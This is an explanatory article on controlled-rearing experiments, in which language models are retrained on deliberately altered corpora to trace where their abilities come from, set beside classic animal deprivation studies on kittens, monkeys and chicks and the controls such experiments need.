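# Retraining neural networks on altered data to find where their features come from

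## What a retraining experiment asks

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) deleted every phrase they could detect of the type "a beautiful five days" from a 100-million-word collection of English text and trained small language models on the rest. They tested whether the models scored such phrases above four scrambled or incomplete versions of each. These models got 47% of the test items right. Models trained on the full text got about 70%, and guessing would get 6.25%.

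This is a controlled-rearing experiment, in which the experimenter chooses the experience an animal or network learns from, to see what that experience contributes. The name comes from work with animals such as newborn chicks, whose surroundings a researcher can control from hatching. For a neural network, the experience is the training data. The researcher changes something in the data, trains a new network on the result, and checks whether a given ability or internal mechanism still forms. In the case above, the fall from 70% to 47% measures how much the models gained from training on the phrase itself. The rest of their success came from related English sentences, a few phrases that the deletion missed, or the way such networks learn.

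### How a network is trained

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit receives activation from other units or from the outside world and generates an output (Frank, Monaghan and Tsoukala, *Neural network models of language acquisition and processing*). Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. The weights stay fixed after training, but the units' outputs, called activations, differ from input to input. Trott's *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* compares the weights of a language model to a giant equation that turns input into output.

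A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list; the list for Misra and Mahowald's models had 16,384 entries. Nearly all current language models use a design called the Transformer, and Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes its most common variant as learning from next-word prediction. At the start the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, reads off the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that probability higher. It does this over and over, through the whole text and usually through the text several times. Written as a formula, training lowers the quantity

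L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(w_{i+1} | w_1, …, w_i)

where θ stands for all the weights, w_1 to w_i are the tokens so far, and the sum runs over every position in the training text. Nobody writes in a rule of grammar. Whatever a model ends up knowing about "a beautiful five days" came in through these small shifts, helped or hindered by its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training procedure to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

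The trained network also depends on chance, because the starting weights are random and the order of the training text usually is too. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so the same seed, data and program should in principle produce the same network. A different seed produces different weights and slightly different test scores, even on identical data. Misra and Mahowald therefore averaged their results over three runs with different seeds.

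A Transformer's units form layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes a set of shares over the tokens up to that point and copies information from the tokens with large shares into the current position. For example, to predict "are" and not "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", the model needs information at "cabinet" that "keys" is plural. A head that gives "keys" a large share at that point can supply it.

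A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, for instance as a direction in its activations. The activations at one position are a long list of numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. If inputs with some property consistently lie further along one line through that space, the line is a direction for the property. Millière gives an example from an earlier kind of model that assigns each word a single point. The step from "walk" to "walked" runs parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam", so the past tense corresponds roughly to one direction.

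A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the keys example, the circuit might include a unit in an early layer that responds to plural nouns, the head that carries this information forward, and later units that raise the probability of "are".

### Contents, function and origin

A researcher who finds such a circuit can ask what the network contains, what a part of it does, and why that part formed. Answering each question requires a different kind of evidence.

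As Trott points out, we know a language model's exact weights, its training data, and more or less which algorithm trained it. But those facts don't tell us how this arrangement of weights helps the model predict the next word. To find out what a network contains, researchers record its activations on many inputs and look for a pattern that tracks some property, often by fitting a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. A successful classifier shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it to produce its output.

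Researchers use ablation to find out what part of a trained network does. They set the output of one attention head to zero, or to its average value, and see which predictions get worse. If "the keys to the cabinet is" becomes likely, the head was contributing to subject-verb agreement. If nothing changes, the head may still matter, because another head may do the same job. Ablation gives causal evidence about the finished network, but it doesn't show why the head formed. The head might have formed because the training text had thousands of sentences with a noun between subject and verb, or because simpler sentences already favor a mechanism that also handles the hard ones. Ablation can't distinguish between these explanations because it would have the same effect in both cases.

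The way to find out why part of a network formed is to change the training data and train again. Ablation removes one part from a trained network, and the other parts, which developed alongside it, cannot adjust. In retraining, the whole network develops on the new data and can acquire the same ability in another way. The two methods can therefore give results that seem contradictory. Ablating an attention head may destroy an ability, while retraining without the sentences that seemed to require that head leaves the ability intact, because other sentences were enough to produce it.

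Misra and Mahowald use "ablation" for deleting sentences from a corpus, but the word can also mean removing part of a network, so readers have to check which is meant. They also mention the intermediate option of editing a trained model to delete its knowledge of a construction. This would take much less computation than repeatedly training from scratch. They warn, though, that editing may not remove the knowledge completely, and the edited model has still been trained on the original data.

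### Why a match with the data is not enough

Counting how often a pattern appears in the training text takes less computation than retraining a model. But even if the pattern is common and the model has a matching feature or preference, the one may not have produced the other, as a case from English word order shows.

English speakers can say "gave the dog a bone" or "gave a bone to the dog", a choice linguists call the dative alternation. Speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,000 such sentences from a corpus of the kind they used for training. On average, the recipient was the shorter phrase when it came first and the longer one when it came last. Their model had the same tendency, favoring the "gave the dog a bone" order less when the recipient was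 longer relative to the thing given (a correlation of −0.43).

The model's preference matches the data, but this match has two possible explanations. The model may have learned the preference from dative sentences, or it could have learned from all the other sentences that short phrases tend to precede long ones in English, and applied that general habit to datives. Counting sentences in the original corpus cannot decide between these explanations, because the corpus contains both kinds of evidence. Training on corpora that contain only one kind, or in which the two conflict, does separate them. When Yao and colleagues removed the datives, the short-first preference still emerged. When they kept the datives but flipped each one into the opposite order, the usual preference disappeared, so both sources contribute.

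Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, likewise note that children do not necessarily use a cue that is available in what they hear. Linguists have found many properties in large corpora that distinguish verbs allowing both dative orders from verbs allowing only one. To find out which of these properties matter to a learner, Misra and Kim taught language models an invented verb such as "pilk" through a single sentence, varied that sentence, and measured how readily the models extended the verb to the order they had not seen. Because each model learned the verb from only one sentence, differences in the outcome had to come from differences in that sentence.

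### Same recipe, two corpora, one measurement

The basic comparison has a simple form. The researcher takes the original corpus and makes an altered corpus from it, trains a network on each by the same recipe (architecture, training objective, length of training), and applies the same test to both. The network trained on the original corpus is the baseline model. If A stands for the recipe, D for the original corpus, D′ for the altered one, s for the seed and m for the measurement, then the effect of the change is

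effect = average over s of m(A(D, s)) − average over s of m(A(D′, s))

For the missing phrases, the difference is about 70 − 47 = 23 percentage points. Instead of test accuracy, m can be anything measurable in both networks, such as how strongly a particular attention head attends to a certain kind of token.

*Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) describes a comparison between learners that have the same initial state and learning objective but receive different input. It contrasts this with research on how people acquire language, where researchers can only observe. They may not, for example, raise a child without passive sentences. Researchers can also match networks more closely than animals, because a network can be copied exactly. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses such copies to study how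 earlier training affects later learning. Two copies of one language model received the same rewards, but the rewards depended on the model's own answers for only one of them, and that copy later learned a new task faster. If the learners had been two animals, individual differences could have caused part of that gap.

A comparison reveals more when the corpora differ in fewer ways. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) asked whether children learn language from so little input because the input is especially good. They trained GPT-2, a small Transformer, on about 29 million words from each of several sources and tested it on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect and of which only one is acceptable. Models trained on conversations with young children chose the acceptable sentence 78.3% of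 the time, compared with 82.9% for models trained on a mixture of speech, storybooks and encyclopedia text. This suggests that speech to children is not uniquely good training data, at least for this kind of learner. The result doesn't show what made the mixture better, because the two corpora differ in vocabulary, topic, sentence length and many other ways.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the children's conversations the same and varied only the order of presentation, which was by the age of the child, in reverse, or at random. Accuracy was 75.6%, 77.6% and 76.9%, respectively. Only the order or chance could explain a difference. With three seeds per condition, the scores within a condition had a standard deviation of more than one point, and they concluded that the effect of order was negligible. Someone who had trained only one network per condition might have concluded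 that children learn better when they hear harder sentences first.

### Where the name comes from

Researchers ran retraining experiments on networks well before they agreed on a name for them. The term "controlled rearing" was in use for vision networks by 2021. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) reported "parallel controlled-rearing experiments" on chicks and on networks trained with images from a simulation of the chicks' chamber.

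Later papers on language models often credit the phrase "controlled rearing" to Misra and Mahowald, as *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) does. But the version that Misra and Mahowald posted in March 2024 refers only to training on "a systematically manipulated corpus". The phrase appears in the conclusion of a revised version, in quotation marks and with no credit to anyone. Feng and colleagues, who define the method as manipulating data while holding the model constant, cite Frank's *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition* (2023) for its use with language models, and trace the practice back to work on small networks by Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater in 1999. Yao and colleagues list precedents beginning with a 2021 study by Jaap Jumelet and others. The link to animal research is not in dispute. *Large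 Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a guide to methods, describes the approach as inspired by comparative psychology and draws the parallel with newborn chicks.

Several other terms describe much the same method. Abhinav Patil and colleagues introduced the name "filtered corpus training" in 2024 for training a model on text from which they had removed particular constructions, and the thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) also uses that name. Misra and Kim treat filtered corpus training and controlled rearing as two names for one line of research, although filtering is strictly only removal, and a controlled-rearing study may also replace or reorder sentences. The term "data ablation" also suggests removal.

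*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) uses "corpus perturbation" to mean rewriting the syntax of natural text to produce a language that nobody speaks. The result keeps most of the statistical patterns of real language, but the researcher can usually modify only structures that the source text already has. The alternative is to generate a corpus from an artificial grammar, which gives the researcher full control over the rules, including rules that no known language follows.

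## What animal rearing studies show, and how far the parallel holds

Biologists raised animals with restricted experience decades before anyone trained a network on an altered corpus. Most of the classic experiments concern vision, which researchers can restrict by fitting a mask or stitching an eyelid shut.

### Closing one eye

The primary visual cortex is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In a normal cat, its cells respond best to lines at a particular angle, and most of them respond to both eyes. In the early 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel set out to learn how the cells develop these responses. Wiesel recalls in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (1981) that part of the motive was medical, because children born with cataracts often still saw badly after surgery.

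Hubel and Wiesel stitched one eyelid shut in kittens for the first three months of life. The closed lid let light through but blocked shapes. When the researchers reopened the eye, the kittens were blind in it. Only 1 of 84 cells in the cortex responded to that eye, according to *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, which compares such findings with a computer model. Closing an adult cat's eye for a long time had no such effect.

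Disuse alone does not explain why cells stop responding to an eye that has been kept closed. If the connections from that eye withered only because they carried no useful signal, closing both eyes should leave cells that respond to neither. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that when Hubel and Wiesel closed both eyes, more than half of the cells still responded to both. They also covered the two eyes in turn, so that each eye got plenty of use but never at the same time as the other. Nearly all cells then responded to one eye only.

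The closed eye had lost its connections mainly because the other eye, which Hubel and Wiesel had left open as a control, took them over. Wiesel describes a test of this by Ray Guillery, who closed one eye in kittens and also destroyed a small patch of the retina in the open eye. Closing an eye normally shrinks the cells that serve it in the relay station between the eyes and the cortex. But the closed eye's cells for the part of the visual field that the destroyed patch had covered no longer had any competition from the open eye, and they stayed at normal size.

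Timing mattered as much as the amount of deprivation. In kittens, susceptibility to deprivation peaks at four to five weeks of age and becomes negligible between four and eight months, according to *Fast Recovery of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens following Brief Exposure*. In monkeys younger than six weeks, closing an eye for a few days changed the cortex substantially. In the second year of life, it took months of closure to change the cortex, and in adults closure had no effect. Wiesel describes a monkey that had one eye closed from day 21 to day 30 and then lived with both eyes open for four years. It slowly regained some use of the eye, but most of the cells recorded still did not respond to that eye.

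A sensitive period is a stretch of life in which experience has an unusually strong effect. Knudsen (2004), in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, reserves "critical period" for cases in which later normal experience cannot repair the damage. A brain can have many sensitive periods. When Wiesel and his colleagues opened a monkey's closed eye at three weeks and shut the other one, the reopened eye regained territory in the lower part of one cortical layer but not in the upper part, where the period had apparently ended.

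### Instructing, permitting and maintaining

Closing a kitten's eye undoes connections that were there before the deprivation began, rather than preventing the kitten from learning to see with that eye. Wiesel's group recorded from newborn monkeys that had never seen shapes and found that their cells already preferred lines at particular angles, and that many already responded to both eyes. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, add that even in a normal cat, cells do not divide neatly into left-eye and right-eye cells, so closing an eye shifts a balance that already exists.

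In this case experience *maintains* a structure, which forms without it but decays if it never comes. Experience can also *instruct*, when its content determines what forms, as when a child who hears Japanese learns Japanese. In an intermediate role, experience only *permits* a structure to form, so some experience has to occur but its content does not determine the outcome. A possible example is the separation of signals from the two eyes into alternating bands in the cortex. Wiesel found that this happens in monkeys even in the dark, whereas kittens seem to need visual experience for it. Nothing a kitten sees resembles the bands, so the experience probably permits them without supplying the pattern.

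Depriving an animal of an experience cannot by itself show whether that experience instructs, permits or maintains a structure, because in all three cases the animal ends up without the structure. Detecting maintenance requires looking for the structure before the deprivation has had time to act. Detecting instruction requires changing the content of the experience and checking whether the structure changes to match.

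### Kittens raised among stripes

Selective exposure changes the content of what an animal sees by showing it plenty, but all of one kind. *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* (Blakemore and Cooper, 1970) begins with an experiment by Helmut Hirsch and Nico Spinelli, who raised kittens with one eye viewing vertical stripes and the other horizontal ones. Of 21 suitable cells, 20 preferred the orientation that their eye had seen.

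Blakemore and Cooper kept kittens in a drum with vertical or horizontal lines painted on its inner wall for several hours a day, and in a dark room with their mothers the rest of the time. After several months, cells that responded most strongly to the familiar orientation were more common than others. Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk repeated the experiment in 1975 but could not reproduce the result with statistical significance, as Tanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2020) recount in *Development and Reorganization of Orientation Representation in the Cat Visual Cortex*.

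Sampling may have been part of the difficulty. An electrode picks up a limited number of cells, and neighboring cells tend to prefer similar angles, so forty cells from a few spots carry much less information than forty scattered at random. A lopsided count can easily arise by chance. Later groups imaged a whole stretch of cortex at once and did find that the orientation the kittens had seen had expanded, taking up as much as twice the area of the orientation at right angles to it. The cortex still responded to every orientation, including those the kittens had never seen.

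Tanaka, Tani and colleagues (2009), in *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex*, replaced the drum with goggles whose lenses stretched everything in one direction. Kittens could wear them all day in an ordinary cage, with no hours of darkness in between. Kittens that started wearing them between days 16 and 30 had, after two weeks, a marked excess of cortex responding to the familiar orientation. In kittens that started after day 50, less cortex than normal responded to it. This reversal with age may partly explain why experiments that seemed alike disagreed.

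The excess does not necessarily show instruction, meaning that experience changed which orientation a cell prefers. If cells for unseen orientations fell silent, cells preferring the familiar orientation would make up a larger share of those still active, even if no cell had changed its preference. The imaging evidence suggests that some cells did change, because the area of cortex responding to the familiar orientation grew. But unseen orientations still kept a large area, which must owe much to what the kittens were born with. The fairest reading is that experience modestly adjusts an inherited arrangement.

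The same ambiguity arises with text. Removing sentences of one kind resembles deprivation. Flipping each sentence into the opposite order, as Yao and colleagues did with datives, resembles selective exposure, and of the two methods, only flipping can show that a preference follows the content of the data.

One of Wiesel's experiments also shows that it takes care to identify what an alteration withholds. A young monkey saw vertical stripes through one eye for a total of 57 hours, while the other eye stayed shut. Cells that preferred vertical lines came to respond mostly to the open eye, as they do when one eye is kept closed. Among cells that preferred horizontal lines, similar numbers responded to one eye or the other, as happens when both eyes are kept closed. Neither eye had seen a horizontal line, so for these cells both eyes had in effect been closed.

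### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Monkeys and people have areas of cortex that respond more to faces than to other things, and these areas are in much the same place in every individual. This makes it plausible that the face system is inherited. Two groups tested the idea by raising monkeys without letting them see faces, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Yoichi Sugita raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see faces. Their caregivers wore masks, and the animals had toys and decorations to look at. When Sugita then showed them pictures, they looked at faces more than objects on average. He next let each monkey see only human faces or only monkey faces, and their preference shifted toward the kind they had seen. The blog post *Face perception after no experience of faces* (2008) quotes his conclusion that some ability to process faces does not depend on experience,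 and that a broad face prototype narrows during a sensitive period to fit familiar faces.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, hand-raised three macaques, with staff wearing welders' masks to hide their faces, and compared them with four controls that had grown up among other monkeys. They repeatedly scanned the animals' brains while showing them pictures. By 200 days of age, all the controls had clear face patches, areas that responded more to faces than to objects. In the deprived monkeys, this preference for faces was weak, inconsistent or absent. Their areas for hands, bodies and scenes were in the usual places, and their hand areas were on average larger than the controls' (311 against 202 cubic millimeters in the region measured).

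These normal areas are the most persuasive part of the experiment. The deprived monkeys had also grown up without seeing other monkeys, and such an unusual upbringing might have disturbed their brains in many ways. But general damage should have affected the areas for hands and scenes too. The monkeys did see some faces during tests that took up at most two hours a week. This doesn't weaken the result, because seeing faces should have made face patches more likely.

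Arcaro and colleagues also re-examined Sugita's statistics. His deprived monkeys showed no statistically significant preference for faces over objects or ability to tell faces apart, although his controls showed both. Arcaro's own deprived monkeys looked more at hands than at faces in pictures that contained both. These results remove much of the support for an inherited preference, but a non-significant difference in a few animals doesn't show that there is none. Reviewers have continued to cite Sugita's study as evidence for an inherited preference. *Face processing in animal models*, for example, describes his monkeys as showing an innate response to faces.

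Wiesel's problem arises here too, because the monkeys may have been born with a face area that withered for lack of faces. Arcaro and colleagues concede this in their abstract, where they call experience necessary for the "formation, or maintenance" of face areas. They respond that nobody has found a face area in a newborn monkey. In normal animals, face areas emerge over the first five or six months. They also argue that it is nearly impossible to falsify the idea of an inherited face area that nobody can detect at birth and that disappears without faces. The burden of proof does seem to fall on those who propose such an area, though a genetic program could in principle start late.

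*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that even after the deprived monkeys were allowed to see faces, their face areas never became as strong as those of other monkeys. A sensitive period may have closed, or the monkeys may have kept paying less attention to faces because they were used to watching hands. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that in people blind from birth, a region that responds to seen faces in sighted people responded strongly to 3D-printed faces explored by touch. These people had never seen a face, but they had presumably touched some, including their own, so they weren't deprived of all experience of faces.

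### Chicks and networks in the same chamber

A newly hatched chick can walk on its first day and needs no parent, so a researcher can control everything it sees from the start. It also imprints, which means it becomes attached to a conspicuous object that it sees early in life and stays near it. Justin Wood used both facts in a 2013 experiment with 35 chicks. He moved each chick in darkness from the incubator to a chamber with two display walls and no other objects. For a week it saw one virtual object, which rocked through 60 degrees. In the second week, Wood showed that object on one wall, from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new to the chick, and an unfamiliar object on the other wall. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object. The chicks scored 79% for the familiar view and 69% for new ones, where chance is 50%.

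Image-recognition networks usually learn from millions of labeled pictures, so this looked like a sharp difference between animals and machines. To test whether it was real, Lee and colleagues built the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera around it at random, and collected 10,000 images for each combination of object and viewpoint range. They trained each network on unlabeled images of only one combination. The most successful training methods were contrastive. These methods make two altered versions of an image, for instance by cropping it or shifting its colors, and train the network to respond similarly to both.

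Lee and colleagues then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its activations to tell the two objects apart. When they trained the classifier on labeled images from 10 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, networks from every training method matched or beat the chicks on the remaining views. With labeled images from only one or two ranges, the contrastive networks still did about as well as the chicks.

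They conclude that such networks are no more "data hungry" than chicks. The amounts of data are indeed closer than they seem. If a chick takes in ten images a second, it gets about six million in a week without sleep. A contrastive network was trained on its 10,000 images 500 times with random alterations, for a total of at least five million altered pictures. But similar percentages don't show similar abilities, because the tests differ. The classifier learned from labeled examples of both objects, while a chick had seen only one object before its first test and never got a label.

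Lee, Pak and Wood (2021), in *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, came closer to the chicks' actual task. In one version of their model, the average activations for the imprinted object serve as a prototype c, and the probability of choosing the familiar object y⁺ over the unfamiliar y⁻ is

p = Sim(y⁺, c)^γ / (Sim(y⁺, c)^γ + Sim(y⁻, c)^γ)

where Sim measures how close two sets of activations are and γ sets how sharply the choice depends on the difference. The model needs no labeled examples of the second object. Activations from networks trained without labels predicted the chicks' choices about as well as those from a network trained with labels. In this experiment, though, the rearing no longer matched. The networks learned from 240,000 images covering both objects from all 12 ranges, and each chick had spent its first week with one object from one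 range. The researchers also fitted the model's free parameters to the chicks' behavior.

One experiment matched the chicks' rearing, and the other came closer to matching their test. Together they make it plausible that a week with a single object gives a general learning method enough information to recognize that object from new angles. It is still unknown whether chicks learn this way, because they may hatch with much of the ability.

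### What carries over to networks

Experiments on networks avoid several of the obstacles in these studies. Arcaro and colleagues had too few monkeys for robust comparisons between the groups, and each animal took about a year to raise. With exact copies of a network, a researcher can repeat the comparison as often as the budget allows. The researcher can also measure every unit, which largely removes the sampling problem of the stripe experiments. Copies saved throughout training can show whether a feature never formed or formed and then faded, which Arcaro and colleagues could not determine. And the training data are the network's entire experience. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed all images with faces from the training data in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived*, and their network had no sense of touch to make up for the loss.

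Competition can still make retraining results misleading. Removing one kind of example from the corpus raises the share of every other kind, so a feature may weaken because its evidence is gone or because something else now has more influence on the same weights. The baseline model is a separate network and cannot take anything over from the altered one, whereas the open eye took over from the closed one.

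The biggest difference is the starting state. A newborn monkey has a visual system shaped by evolution, including an orderly map of the visual field that, according to Arcaro and colleagues, extends into the regions where face patches later form. It has also already had a kind of training that masks and stitched eyelids do not remove. Nerve cells in the eye fire spontaneously before birth, and signals from the two eyes begin to separate in the cortex a few days before the monkey is born.

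A monkey that prefers faces without having seen any may have inherited the preference. A language model usually starts from random weights, so if it prefers a kind of sentence that it never saw, the preference must come from the remaining data or from its inductive bias. That bias can be considerable, and some units in image networks respond selectively before any training. Lee and colleagues' networks also had built-in biases. Their layered design resembles the visual cortex, and the contrastive methods trained them to treat a recolored or mirrored object as the same object.

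Animals also choose much of their own input. Arcaro and colleagues found that control monkeys looked at faces well before they had face patches, and propose that this habit helps to produce the patches. Monkeys deprived of faces learned to look at hands instead, so the deprivation changed both what the animals could see and what they looked for. Lee and colleagues' networks learned from images collected by a randomly moving camera, so they had no influence on their input. The same is true of a model trained on a fixed body of text.

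Sensitive periods have a partial counterpart in network training. Many training recipes, including that of Lee and colleagues, make smaller changes to the weights toward the end, so a network would learn less from a kind of image that appeared only then. What a network has already learned may also limit what it learns later. Tanaka and colleagues simulated the connections from the eye to the cortex and trained the simulation on stripes of 12 orientations, then on vertical stripes alone. The longer the first stage lasted, the fewer cells came to prefer vertical. Removing examples throughout training is therefore a different experiment from removing them only from the first half.

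## Choosing what to change in the training data and what to hold fixed

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a language model learns about "a beautiful five days" from the phrase itself. They could delete the sentences that contain it, scramble it, make it rarer, leave it in place without training the model to predict it, or generate a new corpus. Each method also changes something besides the phrase, so the experiment needs controls for those changes.

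### Five kinds of alteration

Most studies remove examples. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, wrote 15 filters for English Wikipedia text, each of which removed every sentence that matched a different grammatical pattern. This also removed everything else in those sentences. The filter for subjects with a prepositional phrase, such as "a sketch of lights", removed 18.5% of all sentences. Long sentences were more likely to match, so the remaining sentences were shorter on average. Even after Patil and colleagues cut every corpus to 2.4 million lines, the corpus made with this filter had about 4% fewer tokens than the unfiltered one.

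Some of their filters were narrower. The passive filter deleted a sentence only if it used a verb from the test items in the passive. The training data still contained those verbs in the active and other verbs in the passive. A filter like this tests whether a model extends a known construction to words it hasn't seen in that construction, but it can't show whether the model would learn the construction without any examples.

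Replacing examples with an altered variant keeps the words and the topic. Misra and Mahowald changed phrases like "a beautiful five days" to "a five beautiful days" or "five beautiful a days" and left the rest of the sentence alone. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions, which reduced a model's gender bias in identifying whom a pronoun refers to. But a model trained on thousands of instances of "a five beautiful days" has both lost evidence for the right order and gained evidence for a wrong one, and a lower score reflects both changes. Yao and colleagues flipped datives too, but they avoided this problem with another corpus in which every dative appeared in both orders. The training data still contained datives, but these no longer favored either order. The short-first preference weakened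 but persisted.

Changing how often something occurs tests a more specific claim than removing it. In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen asked why English speakers accept "the cup was dropped by a boy" but not "one hour was lasted by the meeting". One hypothesis is that learners notice how rarely "last" occurs in the passive. Originally, the corpus had 723 active transitive uses of "last" and 4 passive ones, compared with 3,279 and 1,146 for "drop". Leong and Linzen kept 3,253 active and 18 passive uses of "drop", which gave it the same ratio as "last" but also made these two uses combined about a quarter rarer. This lowered the models' acceptability scores for the passive of "drop" relative to its active. The same happened in all 12 verb pairs they tried, but in 11 of them the altered verb remained more acceptable in the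 passive than the verb whose ratio it now had. The ratio therefore affects the scores, but it can't be the only influence on them.

A researcher can get a similar result without touching the text by giving some tokens more weight in training. The quantity that training lowers then becomes

L(θ) = − Σ a_i log p_θ(w_{i+1} | w_1, …, w_i)

where a_i is 1 for every token in ordinary training. Setting it to 3 for the tokens of one sentence has roughly the effect of including that sentence three times.

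Loss masking sets a_i to 0 for chosen tokens, so they stay in the text but the model isn't trained to predict them. If the researcher masks "five" in "a beautiful five days in Texas", training never raises the probability of "five" after "a beautiful". The model still uses "five" as context when predicting "days". Masking therefore separates learning to predict a token from learning to use it as context, while keeping the text's vocabulary, topic and length the same. But masking one word doesn't withhold the whole phrase, because the model still learns that "days" can follow "a beautiful five". Masking can also remove the training pressure to develop a mechanism that would have predicted the masked tokens.

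A researcher who creates synthetic data has to decide everything about it, including details they may have no opinion on. *From Parallels to Divergence* points out that someone who generates a corpus from an artificial grammar usually has to specify how often each word and construction occurs, and that it is hard to reproduce how particular verbs go with particular nouns in natural text. As a compromise, the paper extracts the meanings of real sentences and rewrites them under different grammars.

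Leong and Linzen used synthetic data on a smaller scale, inserting an invented verb into ordinary text. GPT-4o wrote 2,000 sentences in which the verb strongly affects its object ("The thief robbed the jewelry store") and 2,000 in which it hardly does ("The property bordered the national park"). They replaced the original verb with the invented one in 0 to 2,000 sentences of one kind and left the rest unchanged, so the corpus stayed the same size. But the test sentences with strongly affected objects were two words longer on average, which is probably why the models gave them lower scores. The difference should cancel out in their main measure, which compares the active and passive versions of the same sentence.

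### Calculating the effect

Patil and colleagues subtract the baseline model's accuracy from the accuracy of the model trained on the altered corpus, so a drop in accuracy is negative. When scores are averaged over seeds, this difference equals the effect of a change as defined earlier, with the sign reversed. We call it the raw effect, Δ(D′), where D′ is again the altered corpus.

This difference includes whatever harm comes from losing any data at all. To estimate that harm, the researcher trains a matched control, a model whose training data have lost an equal amount of comparable but irrelevant material. If D_c is the control's corpus, then

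corrected effect = Δ(D′) − Δ(D_c)

In an invented example, the baseline model scores 70 on a test, a model trained without the sentences containing the pattern scores 52, and a control model trained without the same number of randomly chosen sentences scores 68. The raw effect is −18 and the control's is −2, so the corrected effect is −16. Of the 18 points lost, removing the pattern accounts for 16 and having less data accounts for the other 2.

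The baseline cancels out of this calculation, since 52 − 68 also gives −16, but it is still needed to show how far the control fell. A fall from 70 to 40 would suggest that the corpus was too small to lose any part without serious damage. The baseline model must also have learned the pattern. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on minimal pairs such as "Should I ever join?" and "I should ever join". Models trained on the full corpus chose correctly only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so any further fall is hard to interpret as lost knowledge.

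In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) studied how models learn to avoid sentences like "Tom laughed me". Before altering the training data, they confirmed that their baseline models preferred sentences like "Tom made me laugh". A model that favored "made" in every sentence would also pass this check, so they tested verbs such as "hit", which normally take an object, and found that the models preferred the version without "made".

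The comparison is more precise if the models also share their random choices. Dai and colleagues started each altered model from the same weights as its baseline and presented the remaining sentences in the same order. They also tested both models after the same number of passes through the data, even if the altered model did better after a different number.

### What each control rules out

Keeping the number of training tokens equal ensures that the altered model isn't worse simply because it was trained on less text. Among Patil and colleagues' Transformers, those with fewer training tokens predicted unseen text less well, with a correlation of −0.976 between the number of tokens and the prediction error, even though the corpora differed in size by only a few percent. Misra and Mahowald repeated other sentences to replace the tokens they had deleted. This makes the repeated sentences more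 frequent, an effect that is negligible after deleting 2,448 phrases but less so after deleting 571,874 utterances, as they did in one condition.

Removing the same amount of text at random can control for the loss of varied text, which repeating the remaining text doesn't restore. How well it does so depends on how closely the researcher matches the randomly removed text to the targeted text. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) compares two conditions for models trained on speech recorded around young children. One removed the child's own utterances, and the other removed the same amount of speech at random. For all 10 children, removing the child's speech made new text harder to predict than random removal did (9.76 against 9.50 bits per word on average). Scores on two grammar tests were about the same in both conditions. A child's utterances presumably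 differ from the average utterance in length and vocabulary as well as speaker, and random removal doesn't control for those differences.

Dai and colleagues matched their control more closely. For each sentence they removed, they took one of the same length and with similarly common words out of the control's training data. For a second control, they removed the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test items, to check whether missing words alone could explain the result. This did less harm than removing the sentences under study.

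Wang and colleagues held the frequency of each verb fixed. In their corpus, "laugh" occurs 1,781 times as a verb, 99 of them in sentences like "she made me laugh". They trained one model without those 99 sentences and another without 99 other uses of "laugh", so the verb was equally frequent in both training sets. According to one theory of how children learn, hearing "made me laugh" teaches them not to say "laughed me". For most of the verbs tested, the models showed the opposite effect, as removing sentences like "made me laugh" made sentences like "laughed me" less probable. Comparing only with a model trained on the original corpus would have mixed this effect with the effect of having fewer examples of the verb.

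It also helps to test items that the alteration should not affect. Leong and Linzen found no significant change for the verbs they had left alone, which is evidence against general damage to the model. The normal hand areas in monkeys that had never seen a face were similar evidence.

A replacement variant can show whether the model would have learned any pattern of the same size. Misra and Mahowald replaced phrases like "a beautiful five days" with "five beautiful a days" in the training data, then tested the models on new phrases in the scrambled order. These models scored 37% on the order they had seen, while models that had seen neither order scored 47% on the real one. If the two scores had been equal, success on the real phrase would be little evidence of anything specific to English. The 37% is still well above guessing, which makes the comparison useful, because models would have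 been certain to fail on a variant that couldn't be learned.

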